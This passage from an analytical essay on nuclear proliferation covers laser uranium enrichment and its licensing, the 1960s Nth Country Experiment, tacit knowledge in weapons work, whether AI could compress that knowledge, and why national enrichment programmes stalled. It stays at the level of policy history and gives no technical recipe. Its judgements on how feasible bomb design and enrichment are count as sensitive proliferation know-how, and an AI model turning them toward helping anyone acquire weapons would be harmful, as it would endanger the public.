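Slakey also calculated that even if SILEX captured the whole American fuel market, it would save a household at most $1.85 a month on electricity. Slakey and Cohen concluded that the public benefit was too small to outweigh the risk. Acton agreed that consumers would gain little, because the most expensive supplier in the market sets the price of enrichment and a cheaper producer mostly keeps the difference. Neither argument includes the value of a secure fuel supply, which seemed more important after Russia invaded Ukraine than it had in 2012.

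GE Hitachi had commissioned a proliferation review from outside experts, who concluded that a commercial SILEX plant would pose no greater risk than a centrifuge plant and that the technology was well beyond the reach of the countries then seeking nuclear weapons. The company kept the review private, saying it contained proprietary information. Acton said it was seven pages long, including three pages of reviewers' biographies. A critic complained to the local radio station WHQR (2012) that the company was assessing its own risks. A GE spokesman replied that the reviewers were independent and among "the foremost proliferation experts in the world".

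The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted the licence in September 2012 and rejected the petition the following June. It gave its reasons in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). The NRC argued that a company's assessment would be of little value because the company has no access to secret intelligence, and that proliferation policy belongs to the President, Congress and the State Department. It also said that its own rules already protect the material and the classified technology at each plant, and that the government had assessed SILEX in 1999, before allowing it into the country.

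The first reason is good, but it also takes away most of the value of GE Hitachi's reassuring review. The last is weaker than it looks. The NRC says that an assessment like the one in 1999 examines whether an agreement with a foreign government contains adequate safeguards and controls, but the physicists were asking whether a profitable American plant would lead other countries to copy it. Scientific American described the same concern, that a working plant could encourage imitators even if every detail stayed secret.

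Acton complained that nobody in government had tried to answer this question. The NRC left the matter to the executive branch, which ignored it. He did not think the answer was obvious. Refusing the licence was also risky, because Silex Systems might have tried to take the process to another country, and the US government might not have been able to stop it.

### From one licence to the next

GE Hitachi never built the Wilmington plant, which CSIS attributes to low uranium prices. Silex Systems now owns most of the licence holder, Global Laser Enrichment, and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco owns the rest. The US Department of Energy stores large amounts of depleted uranium from the old diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Global Laser Enrichment now wants to extract some of the U-235 that remains in it, which CSIS says would not be profitable with centrifuges.

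In May 2025 the company began a large-scale trial at Wilmington, which it expected to produce hundreds of kilograms of LEU. It said the results made it confident that the technology could be used commercially, according to World Nuclear News' *GLE completes landmark laser technology demonstration* (2025). The NRC licensed the Paducah plant on 30 November 2026 after a 16-month review. The licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year, about 47% of what American reactor operators bought in 2025. Mercer (2026) reports in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* that the project should cost $1.76 billion and start production in 2030.

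The owners have not yet made a final decision to invest. The chief executive of Silex Systems said in World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) that, subject to that decision, Paducah "could become" the first laser plant to produce nuclear fuel. The caution is sensible because the 2012 licence led to no plant. Since then, the company has completed a large trial and gained Cameco as a long-term customer, and the market has become short of non-Russian supply.

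A second American laser venture, LIS Technologies, hopes to compete. Its co-founder Christo Liebenberg called lasers the "holy grail" of enrichment in R&D World's *A new method of uranium enrichment*. The article presents the venture's method as a possible solution to the scaling problem that has held back laser enrichment for fifty years.

### Easier to hide, or too hard to build?

Concerns about laser enrichment start with the advantages its developers advertise. A plant that is smaller than a centrifuge plant and uses less electricity would be harder for other governments to detect. The American Physical Society's introduction to Raizen and Slakey's *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, the text of a debate between two physicists, warned that an extremely efficient plant could fall below the limit of detection. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* adds that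 fewer enrichment stages could shorten the time a country needs to produce HEU, and that inspectors have designed their methods around centrifuges.

GE Hitachi's reviewers took the firmest opposing view, judging the laser technology beyond any country then trying to get the bomb. Earlier, Boureston and Ferguson's *Separation anxiety* had reported that some analysts thought lasers too difficult for countries without highly advanced technical infrastructure. Boureston and Ferguson themselves saw both "formidable obstacles" and features that made the technology attractive for a secret programme. CSIS calls the barriers "prohibitive" for terrorist groups and worries instead about states that already have advanced industry, such as Iran.

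Most of these writers could be right at once, because a plant can be easy to hide and still hard to build. NTI, despite its concern, says that a secret laser programme would demand highly specialised expertise and that many states would struggle to get suitable lasers. The writers disagree about how long the difficulty will last. Acton gave two reasons to doubt that it would last long. First, A. Q. Khan had copied the centrifuge, and his plant was tiny beside a modern commercial one, so a comparison between two commercial plants is a poor guide to a small one built for weapons. Second, the laser method's secrets would have to stay safe for the decades that a plant operates. Charles Ferguson, then head of the Federation of American Scientists, thought the most important secret had already leaked, namely that companies now considered the method practical.

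NTI's statement that lasers "would certainly lower the barrier" is too strong, because the evidence is thin on both sides. CSIS notes that independent checks of the developers' efficiency claims remain limited, so the critics' fears and the company's sales case rest largely on the same untested numbers. Acton also asked whether SILEX could produce weapons-grade uranium at all. The company answered that controls at the Wilmington plant would keep enrichment to 8% or less, which doesn't show whether the process could go higher.

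Laser enrichment also looks less dangerous when compared with centrifuges. Enrichment plants had already become much harder to detect when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, and lasers could only add to that difficulty. A country able to master laser enrichment could very probably build a basic centrifuge first. Lasers would mainly help a state that had the skill for either method and wanted the one other governments were less prepared to detect. This is a real worry, but it concerns a handful of capable states and would not make nuclear weapons easy to build.

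### Printing the parts

3D printing caused similar alarm, with less basis in physics. A printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, which anyone can copy. In 2015 two academics, Daniel Tirone and James Gilley, wrote in the Washington Post that people could already print guns at home. The headline included the words "Next it Will be Nuclear Weapons. Really." Others suggested that printing would let countries get round sanctions or hide their factories.

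The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, finds no evidence so far that 3D printing has raised the risk of proliferation by states or anyone else. He thinks printing the nuclear material of a weapon is clearly out of reach for now. Printing some parts of the machines that make the material is more realistic, but printing is slow, is difficult for large components and requires manual work before and after. Engineers also know less about how printed parts behave than about conventionally made ones. Using a design file well also takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, though the file itself may be easy to copy.

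Montgomery's finding rests on a 2017 study by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and printers may have improved since then. If a secret programme had used the technology successfully, one would also expect to see no evidence of it. His argument about detection holds however good the printers are. A hall full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as a hall full of ordinary ones, so the plant is no harder to detect. Buying the special materials that printers need can also attract attention, as buying conventional parts did.

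He expects countries that already have advanced weapons programmes to gain most from printing, because they have the skills and machinery to use it. This fits his wider view that new technologies have a small net effect on proliferation, since other governments react to them.

### Three kinds of advance

People who ask whether a breakthrough could make enrichment easy often have different things in mind, and the cases above suggest sorting them like this:

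| Kind of advance | Example | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New physical principle | laser enrichment; in imagination, Bostrom's glass-and-metal bomb | which property of nature the method exploits | turning a laboratory effect into steady production |
| Cheaper version of a known principle | the reliable centrifuge that Zippe helped to develop | the size, power and cost of a plant | making many machines run together for years |
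| Better tools | 3D printing | how people make the parts | everything the parts have to do |

So far, only gradual improvements that made a known method cheaper have clearly weakened the barrier to enrichment. The centrifuge changed nuclear politics only once engineers had made it reliable, long after scientists understood the principle. Laser enrichment, which uses a different physical effect, has not produced a commercial plant after half a century of work. There are few cases to judge from, however, and a future discovery need not follow the same pattern.

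AI-assisted research could plausibly speed up all three, but it would help least with a bomb that needs no fissile material. Physicists have spent more than eighty years measuring how atomic nuclei behave, and a bomb made from glass and metal would contradict those measurements. An AI system might more easily find a new way to separate isotopes, because many physical effects differ slightly between them. Developers would still have to establish what a working plant would cost. The American auditors raised that question in 1991 about a method whose principle experts already trusted, and nobody could answer it.

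AI seems more likely to make known methods cheaper. If Kemp is right, the wartime American centrifuge lacked only a few mechanical solutions that drew on old engineering ideas. An AI research assistant trained on the literature of many fields is good at finding solutions that already exist in another field, and it might have saved the Americans years. They would still have had to build the improved machine and rework it after each failure, which took the Soviet group years. AI can reduce the number of bad ideas a laboratory tries, but the laboratory still has to test the rest. That favours countries that already have laboratories, test equipment and skilled staff, much as Montgomery expects 3D printing to do.

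New tools could make enrichment both easier to achieve and easier to detect. Montgomery's example is that AI could help engineers prototype centrifuge parts more quickly, and could also help other governments find where those parts are being made.

SILEX gives a rough idea of how long development takes after the research has largely succeeded. Global Laser Enrichment has the complete process, experienced staff, legal access to suppliers and the support of the American government, but it still expects to need about five years to get from its 2025 trial to its first commercial production. Licensing and finance take up part of that time, and a weapons programme could skip the licence and build something much smaller. But it would have to do the engineering without the company's experience or its freedom to buy equipment openly.

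## Is weapons knowledge itself scarce?

Global Laser Enrichment's experience would be harder for an imitator to copy than its documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, call these two kinds of knowledge tacit and explicit. Explicit knowledge can be put into words, symbols or diagrams, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge has not been fully written down, and perhaps could not be. People gain it by practice, or by working beside someone who already has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which no child learns from a list of instructions.

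The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". He had a political purpose, according to Michael Dennis (2013) in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an essay for the CIA's journal. If a scientist's knowledge was too personal for the state to possess, the state could not sensibly plan scientific research.

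Specialists generally say that the knowledge needed to design a simple bomb is easy to get. An American weapons laboratory tested this claim in the 1960s, and its staff concluded that it was true. MacKenzie and Spinardi, social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, later gathered evidence that building nuclear weapons also depends on skills that people cannot learn from documents alone, and that the world could lose those skills.

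### Three physicists and a library

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of more states would build nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Nth Country Experiment began in the spring of 1964 at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. It was meant to test how much a newcomer could do without access to secret information.

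The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that gets government documents declassified. Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had worked on weapons. They had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive force, one that would give a small country more weight in its foreign relations.

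The three men could use only published sources and unclassified computing and technical help. A committee at the laboratory supervised them, but they could communicate with it only in writing, because the managers feared that an experienced designer might give something away through a facial expression. They still needed security clearances, because American law made any weapon design secret from the moment they thought of it.

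The work took three years instead of the one Livermore had expected, though it required only about three person-years of labour. It ended in the spring of 1967 with a hypothetical test of the finished design. Dobson and Pipkorn had chosen the harder of the two wartime types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. The laboratory's reviewers noted that the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results.

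Unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the physicists could read twenty years of open literature on reactors, explosives and nuclear physics, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The Manhattan Project had spent two billion dollars to find that out. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Groves telling Congress in 1945 that "the big secret" was that "the thing went off".

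### Did the design work?

The Department of Energy has blacked out the experiment's conclusions about whether the bomb design was practicable. Most people who cite the experiment still treat it as a clear success. Stober (2003), for example, wrote in *No Experience Necessary* that the experiment showed three young physicists with no nuclear knowledge "could design a working atom bomb".

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, examined the surviving parts of the reviewers' critique. The laboratory's own calculations, made with computer programs the physicists did not have, disagreed with at least two of the physicists' figures. The reviewers also called confidence in the expected explosive force "unwarranted". In 2012, the best evidence of success was Dobson's recollection, more than three decades after the experiment, that James Frank, a senior weapons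 designer, had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Wellerstein concluded that nobody outside the government knew whether the design was a flop, but that there was no evidence it had succeeded.

That judgement now needs softening. The National Security Archive has since published Frank's introduction to the secret briefings of 1967 and 1968, in which he told officials that the experiment had succeeded. A State Department notice from the same period describes the design as "workable", but it adds little because its writer had heard the designers' own briefing. Frank's view is stronger evidence, since he had designed warheads himself and edited the laboratory's report. The bomb would probably have exploded, but how powerful the explosion would have been and how sure anyone could have been beforehand are still secret.

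The participants were also stronger physicists than the legend suggests. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore picked its recruits strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They may have had hidden help as well. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could describe an experiment, and anonymous bomb designers would work out the result and send it back. A real newcomer would have to run the experiments itself, and some would go wrong for reasons unrelated to the design.

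### What nobody had to make

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden never produced fissile material or built a bomb. The rules let them assume that their imaginary country had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops able to make five to ten weapons a year. A fictional "Nth Country Treasury" told them they could afford only one kind of fissile material, which they could then assume they had.

Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to material, not know-how. The experiment supports the claim about know-how as far as design goes, but it could not test the claim about material, because the organisers assumed the material was available. The nearest thing to evidence for that claim is an appendix in which one contributor estimated the programme's costs. He called producing the plutonium "the major expense", at $60 million for the plant and about $10 million a year to run it, including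 wages for several hundred people. By comparison, the design had taken two or three people on one-year appointments. The proportions resemble those of the Manhattan Project, though he was estimating on paper and did not have to make the plant work.

### The case that skill can disappear

MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged a common argument against disarmament, that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They agreed that nuclear physics textbooks will survive, but argued that skills decay when nobody practises them. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the people with the skill would die without successors. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of the craft, and in that qualified sense the weapons would have been "uninvented".

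The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated their task. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once the fissile material existed. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought the theoretical problems needed "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to the article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The laboratory even hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples.

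Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of Hanford. Much of the rest was engineering that nobody had done before, but that doesn't mean it couldn't be written down. Oppenheimer's guess about the theory also looks less foolish after the Nth Country Experiment, in which three people completed a design with the help of later literature. He and Wigner failed to foresee the work of turning a design into a weapon.

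The Soviet bomb project suggests that explicit knowledge is not enough to build a weapon much faster. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers decided to copy it. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton later said that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

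More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory that was meant to spare the country "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Building a bomb still took Britain five years. The mission's members knew what the finished parts should be like but often did not know how to make them.

These delays are weaker evidence than they seem. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, and Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in a newspaper summary of their work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that producing the plutonium took a massive effort. The four years therefore include the time spent making the material as well as learning the craft. In Britain, other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff.

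Livermore is a better test, because it did not have to produce its own material. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with access to all of Los Alamos's documents but only a few people who had designed weapons. Its first two test devices failed in 1953, and one of them left its tower standing. Its third, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. Inexperience was not the only cause of the failures, because Livermore had deliberately tried new ideas instead of copying Los Alamos. But a team with money, documents and fissile material still needed several attempts. About a decade later, Livermore asked three novices to design a bomb on paper.

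The early test record counts against the theory. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that every programme outside the United States known to have tested a nuclear weapon by 1995 seems to have succeeded at the first attempt. If the craft were as hard to recreate as Livermore's early failures suggest, at least one of those first tests should have failed. Perhaps those countries succeeded because they chose proven or cautious designs and took their time. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, was so weak that analysts widely judge it a partial failure.

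### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they insisted that these had not replaced personal skill. The programs left out parts of the physics, and test results almost never matched the predictions exactly; a prediction within 25% counted as "pretty good".

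They said that judgement, a feel for which results to trust, filled the gap. One designer had tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A new recruit with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of experienced American designers in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. Judgement was also collective, since senior colleagues reviewed every proposal severely before anything went into production.

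Factory workers also had tacit knowledge. Written specifications were never complete enough to guarantee an identical product, and workers learned to supply what was missing. For one finishing step, engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye.

The interviewees had reason to stress all this, because governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and a designer who wanted to go on testing had an interest in saying that computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem themselves, and add that American designers had spent their careers on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, while a cruder weapon might need much less judgement. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how the American laboratories worked, but they provide little evidence of the minimum a newcomer would have to know.

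### A delay or a barrier?

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their claim by noting that a newcomer knows from past programmes roughly how hard the job is, and can draw on skills from civil nuclear power and ordinary military industry. They also could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

Dennis accepts most of their history but draws a more modest conclusion. He argues that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". The delay is useful to the CIA's readers because it gives other governments time to notice and act.

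His most striking case is Pakistan. China reportedly gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough HEU for two. Dennis thinks the gift barely sped up the Pakistani bomb, because the country's engineers still had to learn how to build one. The case depends on press accounts and on a guess about how fast Pakistan would have moved without the gift. But it is one of the few reported cases in which a state received both the material and the plans, and it suggests that material alone is not enough to make a weapon.

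Dennis also points out that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and users now need only learn to run it. Similarly, laboratories in the 1930s that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to hire a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even if they had read many of his papers. Companies now sell accelerators for use in industry.

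This is a serious problem for the uninvention argument. During two generations without nuclear weapons, civil industry would keep turning related skills into equipment that anyone could buy, so a government that started again would have more to work with than was available in 1942. Later work on disarmament has moved towards a broader view. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling the materials and institutions of a weapons complex.

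States can also train their own experts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would leave for Libya, North Korea or Iran. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that no such exodus took place. Successful programmes almost always relied on their countries' own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad in peaceful nuclear work before returning home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Dennis describes an apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who taught specialised skills in Iran, but one such case does not show that a programme can import its workforce.

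On this evidence, the relevant skill is slow to acquire but not scarce in the way HEU is. A medium-sized country with universities, a civil nuclear programme and patience can develop that skill, but a small group cannot easily do so because it has nowhere to send people for training and no industry for them to practise in. Looking back after the September 2001 attacks, Selden thought a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

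### Where the two bodies of evidence meet

The Nth Country Experiment and MacKenzie and Spinardi's history mostly concern different achievements. Dobson and Selden produced a design that a machine shop could supposedly have worked from, while the Soviet, British and Livermore teams had to build devices that worked. Frank called the experiment a success and saw no contradiction in telling the same officials that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought the transfer of "knowledge and understanding" much more difficult.

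The two do overlap on how confident a designer can be without experience. Dobson and Selden believed their bomb needed no test. The reviewers thought they were too sure, and designers interviewed decades later said only experience could settle that sort of doubt. How much this matters depends on the weapon's purpose. A government that wants to deter an enemy needs to believe that its weapon will work. Wellerstein notes that a terrorist might settle for a far weaker explosion, but that the experiment reveals little about that case because its rules required a militarily significant weapon.

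### What a machine could learn from the record

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) contains a much stronger claim about AI. Its authors argue that language models may soon take the place of the skilled staff a weapons programme needs, and that in the worst case the best systems could rival whole design teams within a few years, especially by "compressing tacit knowledge". Whether that is possible depends on why the knowledge is unwritten:

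| Why it is unwritten | Example | Could an AI model learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought to record it | a workshop habit | yes, once someone publishes it |
| Experts cannot put it into words, but their decisions leave a record | a designer's judgement | partly, if it has the record |
| It lies in the hands and senses | a machinist's touch | only with sensors, machines and practice |
| Nobody knows it yet | how a new plant will misbehave | no, someone has to run the plant |

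The best evidence that AI can extract unspoken skill comes from mathematics tutoring. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and summarized their method in three steps. Cho and colleagues gave a language model examples of real conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, and asked it to work out the steps the experts were following. They then gave different sets of advice to several hundred people who had never taught mathematics. Those given the model's advice responded more like the experts than those given the experts' own advice. The model needed to see the conversations, and the gain did not come merely from copying the experts' style.

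The model was GPT-4o, which was old by late 2026, so newer systems may well do better. But tutoring by text suits the method unusually well, because the transcripts contained everything the tutor did and there were hundreds of examples of the same task. The same method might recover some of a weapons designer's judgement from decades of predictions, test results and reviews, even though the designer who tried to write a textbook failed. The states that hold those records keep them secret and would gain the most from such a system, since a newcomer has no comparable archive. The system would also make uninvention less likely, because some of the skill could outlive the people who had it.

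Replacing a design team with AI would also help a newcomer less than it might seem. Livermore got a credible design from three able young physicists working part-time, so design talent was never the expensive part of a weapons program for a state that could hire such people. AI could matter more to a group that can't hire them. Most of a state program's staff work in plants and workshops, where the knowledge is more often hands-on.

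Carrigan describes how engineers in Iran's enrichment programme had the materials and plenty of instructions, but a significant number of their machines destroyed themselves and nobody knew why. The cause was a small detail in how technicians handled parts during assembly. The engineers lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work finding it, though it can be explained in a sentence. An AI model trained on that sentence can repeat it to anyone, and a model that wasn't might still suggest the right thing to check. Either way, the engineers must have machines to assemble and must notice that something is wrong with them.

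Staff discover much of what they know about a plant only by running it. Suppliers change their materials, replacement parts differ slightly from the originals, and new workers do things in new ways. One person quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi said that specifying everything involved in making a weapon "would be an infinite task". AI can store each lesson once staff have learned it, and can probably shorten the search for the next one, but the staff of a plant that has never run have not yet seen the failures they would learn from.

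## What slowed the states that tried to enrich uranium?

South Africa had a nuclear weapon about five years after it decided to build one. Libya started four years earlier and tried for 33 years without getting one, according to the political scientist Jacques Hymans in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). Libya spent enormous sums on foreign equipment, so a lack of it does not explain the failure.

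R. Scott Kemp and Alexander Montgomery explain such gaps differently. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the technology stopped being an obstacle decades ago. He thinks the remaining obstacles are whether a state can run a research programme and whether it wants a bomb. Montgomery thinks the technology often fails to become established in the countries that obtain it, and that stolen plans can even slow a programme down.

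### The case that the technical barrier has gone

For his 2014 article, Kemp studied the histories of 21 centrifuge programmes and worked out what building a centrifuge requires. His research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he explained in MIT News' *3 Questions*. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies.

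He concluded that the barrier was real in the 1950s, when Washington began to keep centrifuges from other countries. Building one then took the most advanced engineering and manufacturing tools available, but those tools became ordinary during the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge stayed the same while the countries that might want one grew more capable, until "what was once difficult is now surprisingly easy".

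Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with what Kemp calls "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and he thinks many or most developing countries could now find those resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reads Kemp as showing that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Jenkins is counting programmes that were independent rather than those with modest resources, but each figure covers about two-thirds of the programmes.

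That share covers only countries that chose to start, so it may leave out governments that never tried because they doubted their engineers. A country with a working centrifuge is also still far from having a working plant. Kemp's evidence is strong on whether an ordinary industrial country can develop a centrifuge, but weaker on how long it would then need to make HEU in quantity.

Kemp accepts that one hard part remains, which is that a state "must know how to run a research and development program". He says that domestic politics, bureaucracy and culture held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, and he expects them to hold back a small number of future programmes.

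Kemp concludes that if most states can build centrifuges, governments should rely less on controlling technology and do more to address the reasons states want weapons. Other countries can try to reduce the threat to a state that wants the bomb out of fear. For states that want prestige, he suggests making the bomb shameful, as chemical weapons have become, though he admits this would take time. He would keep export controls, which make better centrifuges harder to obtain and add to the troubles of a badly run programme.

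Other specialists interpret the record differently. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea turned to foreign suppliers because they could not make centrifuges on their own. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had each written a book on the nuclear trade, argued that countries seeking weapons rarely develop their programmes alone. All four countries did buy abroad, but that does not prove they could not have made what they bought. Montgomery suggests that some of them lacked confidence in their own industry and wanted a quick result.

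### Success became rarer and slower

If the technology has become easier, later programmes should have finished sooner, as many people expected. In the 1960s Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee said centrifuges had put weapons material "within the reach of not just a few but of many nations", according to Time's *Atoms at Retail*. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would find bombs fairly easy to make. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised country could make one in less than three years.

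Hymans found the opposite trend. He counted 17 states that had made a firm decision to pursue nuclear weapons, leaving out those that only explored the idea. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched from 1970 onwards, three had succeeded when he wrote, after an average of about 17 years:

| Country | Start | Years | Outcome by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
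| Libya | 1970 | 33 | abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | bomb |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | bomb |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | bomb |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | ended after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 and counting | uncertain |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | apparently ended by an Israeli air strike |

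The later average is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only three countries, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable because governments hide their decisions and scholars classify them differently. He also dates North Korea's success to its second test, in 2009, because he counts the weak first one as a failure.

The success rate shows that getting a bomb became harder after 1970, but it doesn't separate the effects of bad management from those of the risk of attack and changes of mind. Of the six projects that ended without a bomb, only Libya's and Yugoslavia's clearly collapsed through their own weakness. Foreign military force ended one and probably a second, and South Korea and Brazil stopped for reasons that were at least partly political.

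Hymans tests several other explanations for why some programmes were slow. Lack of nuclear experience doesn't explain it, because the first three nuclear powers had none and finished quickly, while most later ones had run a research reactor for years before they began. Nor does the choice of enrichment over plutonium seem to explain it, at least not by itself. Apart from the United States, which used both materials, six states first succeeded with plutonium and three with HEU. Those three were China and Pakistan, which were among the poorest countries ever to get the bomb, and South Africa, whose project Hymans calls the only truly efficient one launched after 1970.

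Hymans attributes the slow progress to poor management. He argues that scientists and engineers do careful work over many years if their leaders give them resources, let them control how they work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders who meddle, threaten and promote their friends destroy that commitment. Hymans thinks this happens most in "neo-patrimonial" states, where power depends on personal loyalty rather than on rules and offices. He told The Diplomat (2012) that such states had made most of the attempts since about 1970.

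That change in who was trying helps reconcile Hymans with Kemp. The task could become easier for any given country while the average attempt got worse, because the countries best able to build a bomb had mostly built one already or decided not to. After 1970, the countries that could make a centrifuge, which Kemp counts, overlapped less and less with the countries that wanted a bomb, which Hymans counts.

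Some early cases don't fit Hymans's theory. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were both neo-patrimonial states, yet both succeeded, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews with a reply from Hymans. The United States ran the fastest project but scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann thought a simpler explanation for the American speed was that the country was fighting a world war.

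Hymans replied that institutions make some outcomes more likely but do not determine them. In China, General Nie Rongzhen shielded the bomb project from the interference that was normal under Mao, and the work went best when officials who favoured orderly administration had more power. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a good manager can rescue a project in a badly governed country, observers have to study the project itself to judge its management, and by then they usually know whether it succeeded.

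### Four stages at which technology can stall

Montgomery looks at what happens after a state obtains a technology and divides the technology's spread into four stages. In diffusion, a new user gains access to the technology. In adoption, the user puts it into production or widespread use. Integration means changing existing systems to accommodate it. In stabilisation, other governments react by trying to contain or reverse its effects.

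Obstacles differ by stage. Export controls, security and sabotage can limit diffusion. Adoption may fail because the plans leave out tacit knowledge, because mistakes in a complicated machine are hard to diagnose, or because the new user lacks industry that the designers took for granted, such as precision workshops. Integration depends on governance and motive, and a weapons programme already organised around one method of making fissile material may struggle to switch to another.

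A country can have a technology for years without gaining much from it. Kroenig counted at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and Montgomery thinks they had limited success. He expects new technologies to have little net effect because of such obstacles and the reactions of other governments.

The scheme is useful for sorting causes, but almost any outcome will fit it, because a programme that fails must have stalled at one of the four stages and one that succeeds must have got through them all. Its value therefore depends on the cases it is applied to, and Montgomery deliberately picks a case where the spread of technology should have worked if it ever does.

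### What Khan's customers received

Montgomery argues that the centrifuge technology A. Q. Khan stole from Urenco slowed most of the nuclear programmes that used it. In the usual account, Khan used the stolen plans to give Pakistan the bomb, then ran a "Nuclear Wal-Mart" that sped up the programmes of Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took it. His copy was incomplete and partly wrong, and it did not explain the designers' choices, so Pakistani engineers could not easily tell which features mattered. Pakistan dropped its own plans for a simpler machine in favour of the stolen design, which was harder to build, and then had to revise all its other enrichment plans. Kemp estimates that the resulting machine took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for programmes that developed a simple centrifuge on their own.

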